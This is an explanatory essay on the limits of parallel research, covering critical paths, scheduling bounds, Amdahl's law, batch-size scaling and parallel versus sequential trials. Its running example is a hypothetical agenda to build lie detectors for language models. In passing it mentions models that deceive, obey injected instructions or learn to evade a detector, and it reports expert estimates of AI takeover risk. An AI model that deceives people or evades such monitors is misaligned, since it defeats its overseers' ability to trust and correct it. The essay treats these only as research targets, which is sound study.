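# Serial dependencies and the limits of parallel work within one research agenda

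## Why twice the researchers do not finish in half the time

The parallelizability of research is the extent to which several people working at the same time can produce a result sooner. Economists encounter it when they ask how much faster technology would advance if a country employed more scientists, and software managers do when they are offered more programmers for a late project. In both settings, extra people usually help less than their number suggests. If one team would take ten years to answer a question, two teams rarely take five.

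The question also matters to AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people ask in the way people mean it. Some researchers try to train failures out of language models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists ten of these, including sycophancy (the model gives up a true answer because the user believes a false one), deception (under pressure, the model states something it knows to be false) and prompt injection (the model obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing). Other researchers try to define mathematically what an agent or a goal is.

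A research agenda is a set of related research questions that people pursue towards one goal with a shared approach. Arb Research lists dozens of them in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones. Another is lie detection, in which researchers look for signs of deception in a model's output or internal activity. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working full time on technical AI safety doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. We can't infer from this growth alone how much sooner the field's agendas will finish.

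### An agenda of 60 researcher-years

Suppose a hypothetical research agenda aims to build a working lie detector for language models. Its total work, summed over all its tasks, is 60 researcher-years. Researchers can do much of this in parallel. One person can write test questions about medicine while a second writes them about law and a third tries a rival detection method on the same models. Other tasks have to wait for earlier ones. Researchers can't train the detector until someone has built models that lie in known places. They can't test whether a model can learn to evade the detector until the detector exists, and they can't repair it until they understand how it failed.

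The longest chain is the sequence of dependent tasks that takes the most time (project planners call it the critical path). In this agenda it takes 6 years with one researcher on each task. Adding researchers would not finish the agenda sooner unless they could split a task in the chain and work on the pieces at the same time.

The chain requires serial time, which is calendar time during which dependent steps can follow one another. Serial time is easy to confuse with researcher-years because both are measured in years. Sixty people working for one year supply 60 researcher-years, which is all the work in the agenda, but they supply only one of the six years of serial time the chain needs.

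Speedup is the time one worker or team would need, divided by the time several would need together. One researcher would take 60 years to finish the lie detector. Two would take at least 30, a speedup of at most 2. Ten would take at least 6, a speedup of at most 10, which they would reach only if the tasks fit together so that no one was ever idle. Twenty would also take at least 6, and so would two hundred. Doubling the number of researchers can therefore halve the time while the group is small for its agenda, but it saves no time once the group is large.

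### Order, coordination and duplication

Doubling the number of researchers saves less than half the time because some results depend on earlier ones, coordination takes time, and people unintentionally repeat each other's work.

Some steps in a research agenda cannot start until others finish, so the longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time for the work, however many researchers join. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that builds robots and wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify an improvement, put it in place and test it, and it will probably take several such rounds. AI experiments have the same limit, because training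 a model consists partly of computations that wait for earlier ones. A laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but each one takes as long as before unless the chips are also faster. Researchers sometimes also have to understand the last result before they know what to try next.

Coordination, by contrast, takes up working hours. People have to divide the work, explain their findings to each other, and combine the results at the end. Suppose ten researchers on the lie detector each spend one day in five on this. They then supply 8 researcher-years of research per calendar year, so 60 researcher-years of research take seven and a half years instead of six.

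Some finished work is wasted because it duplicates a colleague's. Suppose a sixth of what the ten researchers produce repeats something a colleague has found. Then only about 6.7 of their 8 researcher-years a year count towards the agenda, and they need nine years to finish it.

If the group doubles to twenty and loses the same shares of its time to meetings and repeated work, dividing the work evenly gives four and a half years. But the longest chain takes six years, or seven and a half if the people on it have to attend the same meetings as everyone else, so the project can't finish sooner than that. The losses may not stay at the same rates in a larger group, and much depends on whether they do. Reducing one loss can also increase the other. Members of a group that never meets will often repeat one another's work, but checking every plan against every other plan may prevent this only by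 leaving little time for anything else.

### Why a copied result adds little

Duplication is so wasteful in research because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. A machine or an hour of a surgeon's day is rival, because one person's use of it keeps others from using it at the same time. Paul Romer made nonrivalry the centre of his theory of economic growth, for which he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates the argument with a computer factory. To double its output, a firm can build an identical factory across the street and staff it with equivalent workers. It does not have to invent the computer again, because the second factory can use the same design.

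In symbols, let A stand for the stock of ideas, X for all the rival inputs (buildings, workers, materials) and Y for output, so that Y = F(A, X). Copying the factory doubles X and leaves A alone, and it doubles output:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Research has no such guarantee, because what research adds to is A. If one laboratory finds a set of results R₁ and another finds R₂, the number of new results is

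|R₁ ∪ R₂| = |R₁| + |R₂| − |R₁ ∩ R₂|

where the last term counts the results that both found. When the laboratories do exactly the same work, that term is as large as either of the others, and two laboratories have added what one would have. Trammell makes the point with paperwork: a second copy of the paper or the blueprint is worth no more than having one. One of Romer's favourite examples was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. Once somebody had worked out the proportions, any number of families could use them. A second laboratory that arrived at the same recipe, unaware of the first, would have given those families nothing they lacked.

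Duplicated work can be useful in experimental science, because a second team that independently gets the same answer has also checked it. Errors are common enough that such a check can be worthwhile. But most duplication isn't planned as a check, and by the fifth time a result turns up, little is left to check. Duplication hurts an agenda when two teams each spend a year on the same question, unaware of each other, while a related question goes unanswered.

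### Ten teams for a year, or one team for ten years

Disappointing returns to more research can have two separate causes. Comparing two ways to divide the lie-detection agenda's 60 researcher-years helps distinguish them. One team of six could work on it for ten years, or ten teams of six could work on it for one year.

The ten teams all start from what people knew on the first of January. None can build on results the others will have only in December, and several will probably begin with the same obvious experiment. By the end of the year, they have covered at most one year of the six-year chain. The resulting fall in output per researcher is crowding within a period. All three limits contribute to it, and it would disappear if nine of the teams stopped work.

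The single team has little of this trouble, because it can use each year's results to decide what to do next, and ten years is long enough for the chain of dependent steps. But it will tend to take the easier results first, so a new result takes more effort in its tenth year than in its first. This rising difficulty is called depletion, and it does not depend on how many people found the earlier results or how fast. If the ten teams somehow found in one year everything the single team finds in ten, their next result would be just as hard to get.

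A comparison that holds researcher-years equal, as in the pair of cases, isolates crowding better than one that gives ten teams and one team the same year and compares output per researcher. In a single year, ten teams also get through more of the easy results than one team does, so the same-year comparison mixes the two causes. Holding researcher-years equal is still imperfect, because the rest of the world improves its tools over the ten years and the slow team benefits.

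Much of the best-known evidence for diminishing returns in research follows a field over decades, so it bears mainly on depletion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examined Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of some forty chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper treated the pace of doubling as steady throughout, so each doubling took 18 times the effort by the end. Jones reports that across the fields this research covers, the typical estimate is that research productivity halves every 12 years.

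We can infer little from these figures about what would happen if a laboratory doubled its staff this year. They may even reflect some crowding, since the number of people working on chips in any one year also rose. Bloom and colleagues write that duplication and the need to hire less talented people could well appear if somebody tried to double research within a single year, but they expect both effects to be milder when the increase is gradual. They leave duplication out of their main calculation because, they argue, it would change the size of the decline but not its direction. Even if the growth rate of research effort were halved, which they call an extreme adjustment, productivity would still be falling. That is a reasonable defence of their conclusion about depletion, but it doesn't establish how much crowding there was.

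### Little time and many researchers

For most of the history of science, the distinction between researcher-years and serial time rarely mattered in practice, because no field had a deadline. Some alignment researchers now think theirs has one. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person would have as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than expected, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). These expert judgements could be badly wrong in either direction.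 But if three years is roughly right, an agenda with a six-year chain of dependent steps will not be finished in time at any level of funding, while one with the same total work and a two-year chain might be.

The supply of researchers is also changing. An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. Chen and colleagues estimate that theirs costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while they pay human researchers $150 an hour, so the cost of one human hour would cover about 37 agent hours. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes alignment as having enough promising directions but too few people to pursue them. They write that thousands of such agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours.

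Christiano's account of the plan for alignment relies on something similar. In an interview published the same month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. He gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. As Patel summarises it, the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves during an intelligence explosion, when they rapidly improve their own successors.

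That hope requires doing a great deal of alignment research in very little calendar time. Enough machines and staff can compress months of work into hours if the work consists of separate experiments that can run at the same time. If each experiment depends on the last, the work finishes sooner only if the individual steps get faster. AI systems may also speed up the steps, by thinking faster or choosing better experiments, but that is a different gain from having more systems. Trammell complains that the standard growth models used to study automated research do not account for this difference. In those models, doubling the number of effective researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion. He finds this implausible, and notes that hardly anyone has tried to measure how many researchers a field can use at once.

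## How a chain of dependent results sets the shortest possible time

The lie-detection agenda takes at least six years because some of its tasks have to happen in order. Project planners draw this order as a graph in which each task is a point with a duration. An arrow from task A to task B means that B can't start until A is finished. The arrows can't form a loop, because no task in the loop could ever start. Researchers do repeat steps, such as when they repair a failed detector and test it again, but the graph shows each round as new tasks.

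Suppose the longest chain in the agenda has five tasks. Researchers build models that tell lies in known places (18 months), train a detector on them (18 months) and test whether a model can learn to evade it (12 months). They then work out why the detector failed (12 months) and repair it (12 months). A delay to any task on this critical path delays the whole agenda by the same amount.

Tasks off the critical path have some slack. If training the detector also requires a set of questions that takes 15 months to write, the writers can finish up to three months late without delaying training. Slack also limits how much time a team saves by speeding up a critical task. If someone finds a way to build the lying models in 9 months instead of 18, training can start only three months sooner, because the questions still take 15. The critical path then runs through the questions, and building the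 models even faster would not let training start any earlier.

### The best and worst order for the same tasks

Let W be the total work, L the length of the longest chain, n the number of researchers and T the time they take. The lower limit on T is whichever is larger, the longest chain or an even share of the work:

T ≥ max(L, W/n)

How much longer the agenda could take depends on the order in which people do the tasks. The mathematician Ronald Graham worked out how bad this can get. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, was studying computers with several processors, but the argument works just as well for people. The only condition is that nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start. In that case

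T ≤ L + (W − L)/n

Lecture notes by Chekuri and Kim (2009) give a short proof, which divides the calendar into periods when everyone is busy and periods when at least one person is idle. If someone is idle, no task is ready to start, so every unstarted task must be waiting for one in progress. Tracing back from the task that finishes last through the tasks that held it up gives a single chain, and someone is working on that chain whenever anyone is idle. Periods with idle people therefore add up to at most L. Even if only one person works during those periods, that person completes L researcher-years, and the whole group does the remaining W − L.

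For the lie-detection agenda, with 60 researcher-years of work and a six-year chain, the limits are as follows.

| Researchers | Shortest possible time (years) | Longest time if nobody idles while a task is ready (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 | 12 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 60 | 6 | 6.9 |

The order of the work matters most with ten researchers. In the best case, one of them follows the critical path from the first day and the other nine do the remaining 54 researcher-years of work in six years. In the worst case, all ten spend 5.4 years on everything else, and then nine wait six years while one person works through the chain, for a total of 11.4 years. Graham proved that a group of n people who obey the no-idling condition never takes more than 2 − 1/n times as long as the best schedule. For ten people that limit is 1.9, exactly the ratio of 11.4 to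 6.

Going from ten researchers to sixty doesn't improve the best case, but it cuts the worst case by four and a half years. The extra fifty people mostly protect against doing things in a bad order. These figures leave out time lost to meetings and duplicated work.

Graham also found that adding a worker can delay the finish, even when coordination takes no time. Suppose two people follow a fixed list of priorities: build models that lie (2 months), read earlier work (1 month), write questions (2 months), run three short studies of the questions (2 months each) and, last, train a detector (7 months). The detector needs only the models, and the short studies need only the questions. One person builds the models while the other reads and then writes. At the end of the second month the questions aren't ready, so the person who built the models starts on the detector and finishes it in month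 nine, at the same time as the other person finishes the short studies.

With a third person, the questions and the models are both ready after two months. All three people then take up the short studies, because these come higher on the list. Training the detector doesn't start until month four, and the project ends in month eleven. Moving the detector to the top of the list brings the finish back to month nine. No list can do better, because building the models and then training the detector takes nine months. Graham showed that shortening tasks or removing dependencies can cause the same kind of delay.

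A team that knows its critical path can avoid the worst of this by starting on it first. Finding the best order is much harder, even with a complete dependency graph. Chekuri and Kim prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a schedule less than a third longer than the best, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

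Computer designers often use a simpler formula, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If a share s of the work has to happen one step at a time, and n workers can divide the rest evenly, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of the work is serial, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast. The speedup stays below 10 however many workers are added.

The lie-detection agenda also has a serial share of 10%, since its chain makes up 6 of its 60 researcher-years. Amdahl's law gives 11.4 years for ten people, the same as Graham's upper limit. The two results agree because Amdahl's law assumes that everyone else stops while someone carries out a serial step. That is too pessimistic for an agenda with plenty of other work available. It fits better when a whole laboratory is waiting for one large model, or for one person to decide what to do next. *The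 Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to people who direct AI agents. The agents divide up the routine work, and the decisions that need human judgment make up the serial share.

In 1988 John Gustafson replied that people who get more processors usually take on a larger problem rather than run the same one faster. Suppose the serial steps take 10% of the available time however large the problem is, and all the workers work in parallel for the other 90%. A hundred workers then do 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 times as much work as one worker would in the same time.

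Which of these fits a research project depends on what its results are for. If a company needs a working lie detector before it releases a particular model, the size of the problem is fixed, and Amdahl's law or Graham's limits apply. If the detector already exists and the company wants to know how well it works on fifty models in forty languages, extra researchers can cover more of them in the same year, as Gustafson described. That added coverage doesn't produce the first working detector any sooner, even if the group gets through ninety times as much work as before.

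### Why one result has to wait for another

The arrows in a research graph can stand for quite different kinds of dependence, and some are easier to get around than others.

Sometimes researchers can't pose the next question without a concept from the last answer, so the work has to be done in series. For example, nobody can measure how often a detector misses lies of omission until somebody has decided what counts as one. Liang calls a sequence of such steps a "serial insight chain". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years, and Liang argues that these chains are why the estimate is in years and not months. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure any such chain, and it assumes from the start that a fixed share of decisions needs a person.

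A task may also depend on a tool that isn't ready, as when training a detector requires models that lie. Researchers can often start with an unfinished version of the tool. They could train the detector on the first few models and add the rest later, so the two tasks overlap and the chain gets shorter.

Researchers put off other tasks because a pending result could make those tasks pointless. A pilot study might show that a detector trained on one model never works on another, which would save a team from spending three years on a universal detector. The team could instead start on both universal and model-specific detectors before the pilot ends and abandon whichever one it rules out, which uses more researcher-years but less calendar time.

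Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Liang gives the example of drug trials, which would still take years even if an AI system designed the perfect drug in seconds. Similarly, finding out whether a lie detector still works after a year of use requires using it for a year.

### Training a neural network

Neural network training is a good place to measure a chain of dependent results because every step is the same kind of computation. A network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. The next gradient depends on the changed parameters, so the next step can't start until this one ends. But the examples within a batch don't depend on each other,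 so more chips can process a larger batch in the same time.

A larger batch saves steps because a gradient calculated from a few examples is noisy. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so each step can safely change the model more. Once the gradient estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch hardly improves it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with a formula that later work still uses as its starting point. Let S be the number of steps a network needs to reach a given level of performance, and E the number of examples it processes on the way. S_min and E_min are the smallest values that either could take with any batch size. Then

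(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Since the number of examples equals the batch size B times the number of steps, we can rearrange the formula as

S = S_min + E_min/B

The relation between batch size and the number of training steps has almost the same form as Graham's upper limit. The minimum number of steps corresponds to the longest chain, the minimum number of examples to the total work, and the batch size to the number of people. Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5. Another tenfold increase cuts it by a factor of only 1.8, and the next tenfold increase removes less than a tenth of the remaining steps.

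The point where this happens varies widely. McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from about 20, for a small network that compresses photographs of house numbers, to at least 10 million, for a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Harder tasks generally had larger critical batch sizes. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) estimates a critical batch size of about 570 for networks trained on records of users' actions. On every measure other than the training objective, a batch of 2,048 needed at least as many steps as a batch of 1,024, so the extra hardware saved no time on those measures.

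Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size directly in language models. They continued training saved copies of partly trained models for 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents. The pattern was similar in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 2018 paper had proposed estimating the critical size from the noise in the gradients, but for these models the estimates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

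Another problem with the 2018 formula, as Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, is that it implies a batch of one example is always the best use of a fixed amount of data. People who train language models with the usual methods don't find this. Schaipp fitted a different formula, which treats the batch size and the number of steps as separate inputs. In this formula, the best batch size grows as roughly the 0.57 power of the amount of training data, so ten times as much data calls for a batch about 3.7 times as large and about 2.7 times as many steps. The critical batch size also grows with the data and hardly depends on the size of the model. An earlier estimate, used to plan the experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), is that the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 power of the data. A larger training job can therefore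 use more chips at once, but it also needs a longer chain of steps.

The chain can become very long when data is scarce and a network has to train on the same text many times. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that small batches work better in this case, probably because the noise in their gradients keeps the network from memorising the text. With a long enough deadline, a small batch on 16 chips beat a larger batch on 64. Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and calculates that the best run would take about 340 million steps of 2.1 seconds each, or 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. The experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so Min offers the figure only as an illustration.

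Splitting each step's calculation across more chips can also shorten the step. In Min's simulations, using eight times as many chips made a run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.7 times faster. The corresponding speedup for the 70-billion-parameter model was 3.75 times, and splitting the calculation further gave no additional speedup. If the same speedup applied to the whole 22.6-year run, it would still take about six years.

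### How long training runs last

Companies don't run anything for 22 years, but training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 38 large language models that training times at the frontier had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

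Epoch expects this growth to stop, for economic reasons. A company that starts training now has to use today's chips and methods. If it waits, it gets better ones but has less time before its deadline. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run that lasts t years and ends at the deadline then achieves an amount of effective computation proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

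which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applied this to chips alone, with a rate of 0.281, and got about three and a half years. The newer estimate also counts better training methods. It has chips improving by 1.35 times a year and methods by 3 times, so g is the natural logarithm of 1.35 × 3, or about 1.4. The longest run that makes sense is then 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch's interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

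This limit comes from a simple model. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false, but still puts the practical limit at about a year. Either way, faster progress shortens the limit. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same formula would give less than five months.

In an alignment agenda, the length of a training run matters most when one experiment needs a model produced by another experiment. Suppose researchers want to know whether a safety technique keeps working across four generations of models, each helping to design the next. If each training run takes three months, the training alone takes a year.

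Chan and colleagues mention two possible ways around long training runs. Companies can keep training a finished model instead of starting again, and they can find more efficient methods that reach the same ability with less training. The paper says it is unclear how much either will help, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow automated research.

### When nobody knows the graph in advance

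Graham's limits and Amdahl's law both take the tasks and their order as given. A builder who has put up fifty similar houses can list the tasks beforehand, but researchers discover many of theirs along the way. The five-task chain for the lie detector includes only one round of repairs. If the repaired detector fails in a new way, another round of testing, diagnosis and repair adds three years. An early estimate of the longest chain can therefore be much too short.

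The six-year minimum can also be much too long, because a new idea may make some of the tasks unnecessary. Someone might invent a detection method that no model can learn to evade. Researchers would still spend 12 months testing it, but they wouldn't have to diagnose a failure or repair anything, and the chain would shrink from six years to four. The six-year minimum applies only to one plan for building a lie detector, and other plans may be shorter.

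Training again provides a modest, measured example of shortening a chain. Because the critical batch size rises during a run, Merrill and colleagues tried starting with a batch of 1,024 documents and doubling it twice during training. A model with 1 billion parameters needed 43% fewer steps than with a constant batch of 1,024, and its final error was slightly lower (2.543 against 2.549). Keeping the batch at 4,096 throughout saved 75% of the steps, with a final error of 2.551. These differences in error are small enough that the larger saving might be worth having. Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also help. Schaipp notes that a recent optimizer, Muon, works with larger batches. But these improvements shorten a chain that engineers already understood well, and the remaining steps still have to happen in sequence. They are weak evidence that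 researchers can remove whole stages from an agenda that nobody has completed.

If such shortcuts exist, a larger group has more chances to find one. A thousand researchers can't carry out the five tasks in less than six years, but they may be more likely than ten to discover that two of the tasks are unnecessary. Neither Graham's limits nor Amdahl's law includes this gain. It is also hard to plan around, because people sometimes see a shortcut only after they have done most of the work.

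## When to try several approaches at once and when in turn

Suppose researchers have five ideas for a lie detector that no model can learn to evade. Each idea takes a year to test and has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. If five teams each test one idea in the same year, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The researchers pay for five trials and have the results after a year.

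One team could instead test the ideas in turn and stop at the first success. The overall chance is still 67%, but the team pays for a second trial only if the first fails, for a third only if the first two fail, and so on. The expected number of trials is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

Testing the five ideas one at a time and stopping at the first success uses about a third fewer trials than testing them all at once. But it takes 3.4 years on average, and there is a 41% chance that the first four ideas all fail and the team needs the full five years. A mixed schedule does well here. Testing two ideas in the first year, and the other three in the second if both fail, takes an average of 3.9 trials and 1.6 years.

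The 67% figure holds only if the ideas fail for unrelated reasons. If all five look for the same signal inside the model and that signal turns out to be unreliable, they fail together, and five teams have little more chance of success than one. The economist F. M. Scherer thought this was a real danger. He observed in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) that when one organisation runs several approaches at once, they tend to stay close to the ideas its leading professionals favour.

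### What a little patience saves

Scherer worked out how the expected cost falls as a project spreads its trials over more time. Let N be the number of approaches, M the cost of each, q the chance that any one fails, and T the number of periods, with the same number of approaches in each. Then the expected cost is

E(C) = (NM/T) × (1 − q^N)/(1 − q^(N/T))

He often used the example of approaches with a 5% chance each. Sixty of them give a 95% chance of at least one success, and the formula gives these results:

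| Periods planned | Approaches per period | Expected number tried | Expected periods until the project ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 36.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 10 | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Splitting the trials into two rounds saves almost 24 of them and adds only a fifth of a period on average, while going from six rounds to sixty saves fewer than five more and adds nearly 17 periods. The extra cost of working faster also rises with the chance of success people want. Scherer found that running everything at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods for a 99% chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much for a 50% chance.

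Starting with a few approaches and trying more in each later period costs slightly less than spreading them evenly, because an early success makes the large later rounds unnecessary. With six periods and sixty approaches, the cheapest schedule is 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. It costs only 3.3% less than trying ten in each period, so a manager loses little by choosing the even spread.

Working in turn is cheaper even if researchers learn nothing from a failed trial. If each failure also shows them how to improve the next trial, working in turn becomes cheaper still, whereas trials that all start on the same day can't benefit in this way. Teams working side by side can help each other by exchanging ideas or sharing equipment. Scherer expected these gains to be smaller than those from learning between trials, though he admitted that there was little evidence.

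### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The argument for parallel development came from economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. They thought the Air Force chose weapon designs too early, based on estimates that usually proved wrong. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued for running several projects side by side through the early, cheap stages. He thought this made most sense when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

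In 1961 Nelson illustrated the argument with a hypothetical fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which test flights show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one another $100 million and 50 months. The chance of a good design is 40%. Nelson compared building a single prototype with building several at once. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011, revised from a 2007 paper), Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype, abandoning it if it is poor, and trying another.

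| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prototype | 90 | 58 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Up to two in turn | 84 | 62.8 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average in later development. So a second approach can save money even when speed doesn't matter. Beyond two, the Air Force has to pay more to finish sooner. If a month's delay costs it $1 million, three at once is the best plan. If a month costs less than about half a million, trying up to three in turn is the best of these five. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that in other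 RAND work, too, the benefit fell off quickly after three or four parallel trials.

Scherer preferred to measure the cost of delay by the benefits people miss while they wait. If success brings a large annual benefit, finishing a year earlier adds a year of that benefit, so more parallel trials are worth paying for. In his 2011 calculations, each trial cost $1,000, took a year and had a 1% chance of success, roughly like animal tests of possible drugs. A success was worth $25,000 a year. A company that ran all its trials in the first year did best with 108, for a 66% chance of success. With two rounds, it did best by planning up to 174, which raised the chance to 83% and the expected time from 1 year to 1.42. The second round added a lot to expected profit, but a third and fourth added little.

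In these calculations, one success is enough. When some successes are far better than others, it is worth continuing after the first. Scherer notes that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounts for between 48% and 93% of total profits in the samples studied. He simulated throwing darts at random at boards with 100 payoffs, most small and a few enormous. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, it was worth throwing at least 100 darts, even though about 36 of the first 100 landed on payoffs that an earlier dart had already hit.

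### What a test costs and how long it takes

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, asked how many designs an engineer should test in each round. In their model exactly one of N candidates is right, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs c, and each round of testing causes a delay that costs d. The best number of rounds to plan is

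n = ½ + √(¼ + 2cN/d)

rounded down, and never more than N. If all the candidates are equally likely, each round should test d/c fewer of them than the round before.

Suppose there are 90 possible detection methods, and a round's delay is as bad as running 20 tests. The formula gives three rounds, of 50, 30 and 10 methods. The expected total of tests and delay is then equivalent to about 96 tests, compared with 110 for testing all 90 at once and about 955 for testing them one by one.

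If tests become ten times cheaper, a round's delay costs as much as 200 of them, and the team should test all 90 methods at once. Loch and colleagues describe a similar change in the pharmaceutical industry, where companies went from testing five or ten compounds per round to testing hundreds or thousands once machines could make and screen them cheaply. But if tests become faster instead, so that a round's delay costs only as much as one test, the best plan is 13 rounds, shrinking steadily from about 13 methods to about one. The expected number of tests then falls from 64 to about 50, because the team can stop sooner after a success. Computer simulation had this effect on car design, where it cut the wait for some test results to almost nothing. Automating experiments can therefore favour more parallel work if it mainly makes them cheaper, or less if it mainly makes them faster.

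Successive rounds get smaller in this model but larger in Scherer's six-period schedule. This is mainly because Loch and colleagues assign a cost to every round of waiting, while Scherer's schedule treats a success in the sixth period as no worse than one in the first.

The paper's 1999 draft concluded that tests that sometimes give the wrong answer favour parallel work, since a confident answer requires more rounds of testing and each round takes time. The abstract of the published version states the opposite. An alignment team with noisy experiments shouldn't rely on either conclusion without working through its own case.

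### When each answer narrows the search

In these examples, a failed trial rules out only the approach that failed. Some experiments reveal much more, and in those cases working in parallel helps far less.

Suppose a model was honest early in training and lies at the end, and its developers saved a copy at each of 1,048,576 steps. They want to find the step where the lying began. If the model never stops lying once it starts, testing any copy shows whether the change came by that step or after it. A single team should test the middle copy, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat with what remains. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, this takes 20 rounds.

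Three teams can test three copies at once and divide the remaining steps into four parts, only one of which can contain the change. In general, k teams divide the remaining steps into k + 1 parts each round, so they finish log₂(k + 1) times as fast as one team.

| Teams | Rounds | Speedup | Tests in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| 1,023 | 2 | 10 | 2,046 |

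Choosing the copies more cleverly would not help the larger groups, because k tests of this kind can distinguish at most k + 1 cases. With 1,023 teams, nearly all the tests in each round are on copies that a single team would have ruled out without testing. If the saved copies were in no order, so that each test ruled out only one, 1,023 teams would search about 1,023 times as fast as one.

But more informative results can also make parallel work more useful. Loch and colleagues repeat the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who has to get all ten right before learning anything faces 100¹⁰ combinations, and ten people sharing them would hardly be better off. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, one person needs about 500 tries on average, while ten people could take a dial each and finish within 100 tries.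 With the clicks, people know which parts of their answer are right, so they can work on the parts separately. Engineers try to get the same advantage by designing products as modules that they can test separately. Loch and colleagues warn that this advantage soon disappears when nobody knows how the parts affect each other.

### What haste has cost in practice

Scherer calculated his cost curves from assumptions. He explained that measuring them is exceptionally hard, because hardly anyone runs the same research project twice at different speeds. Researchers have mostly relied on managers' estimates or compared projects that differ in more than speed.

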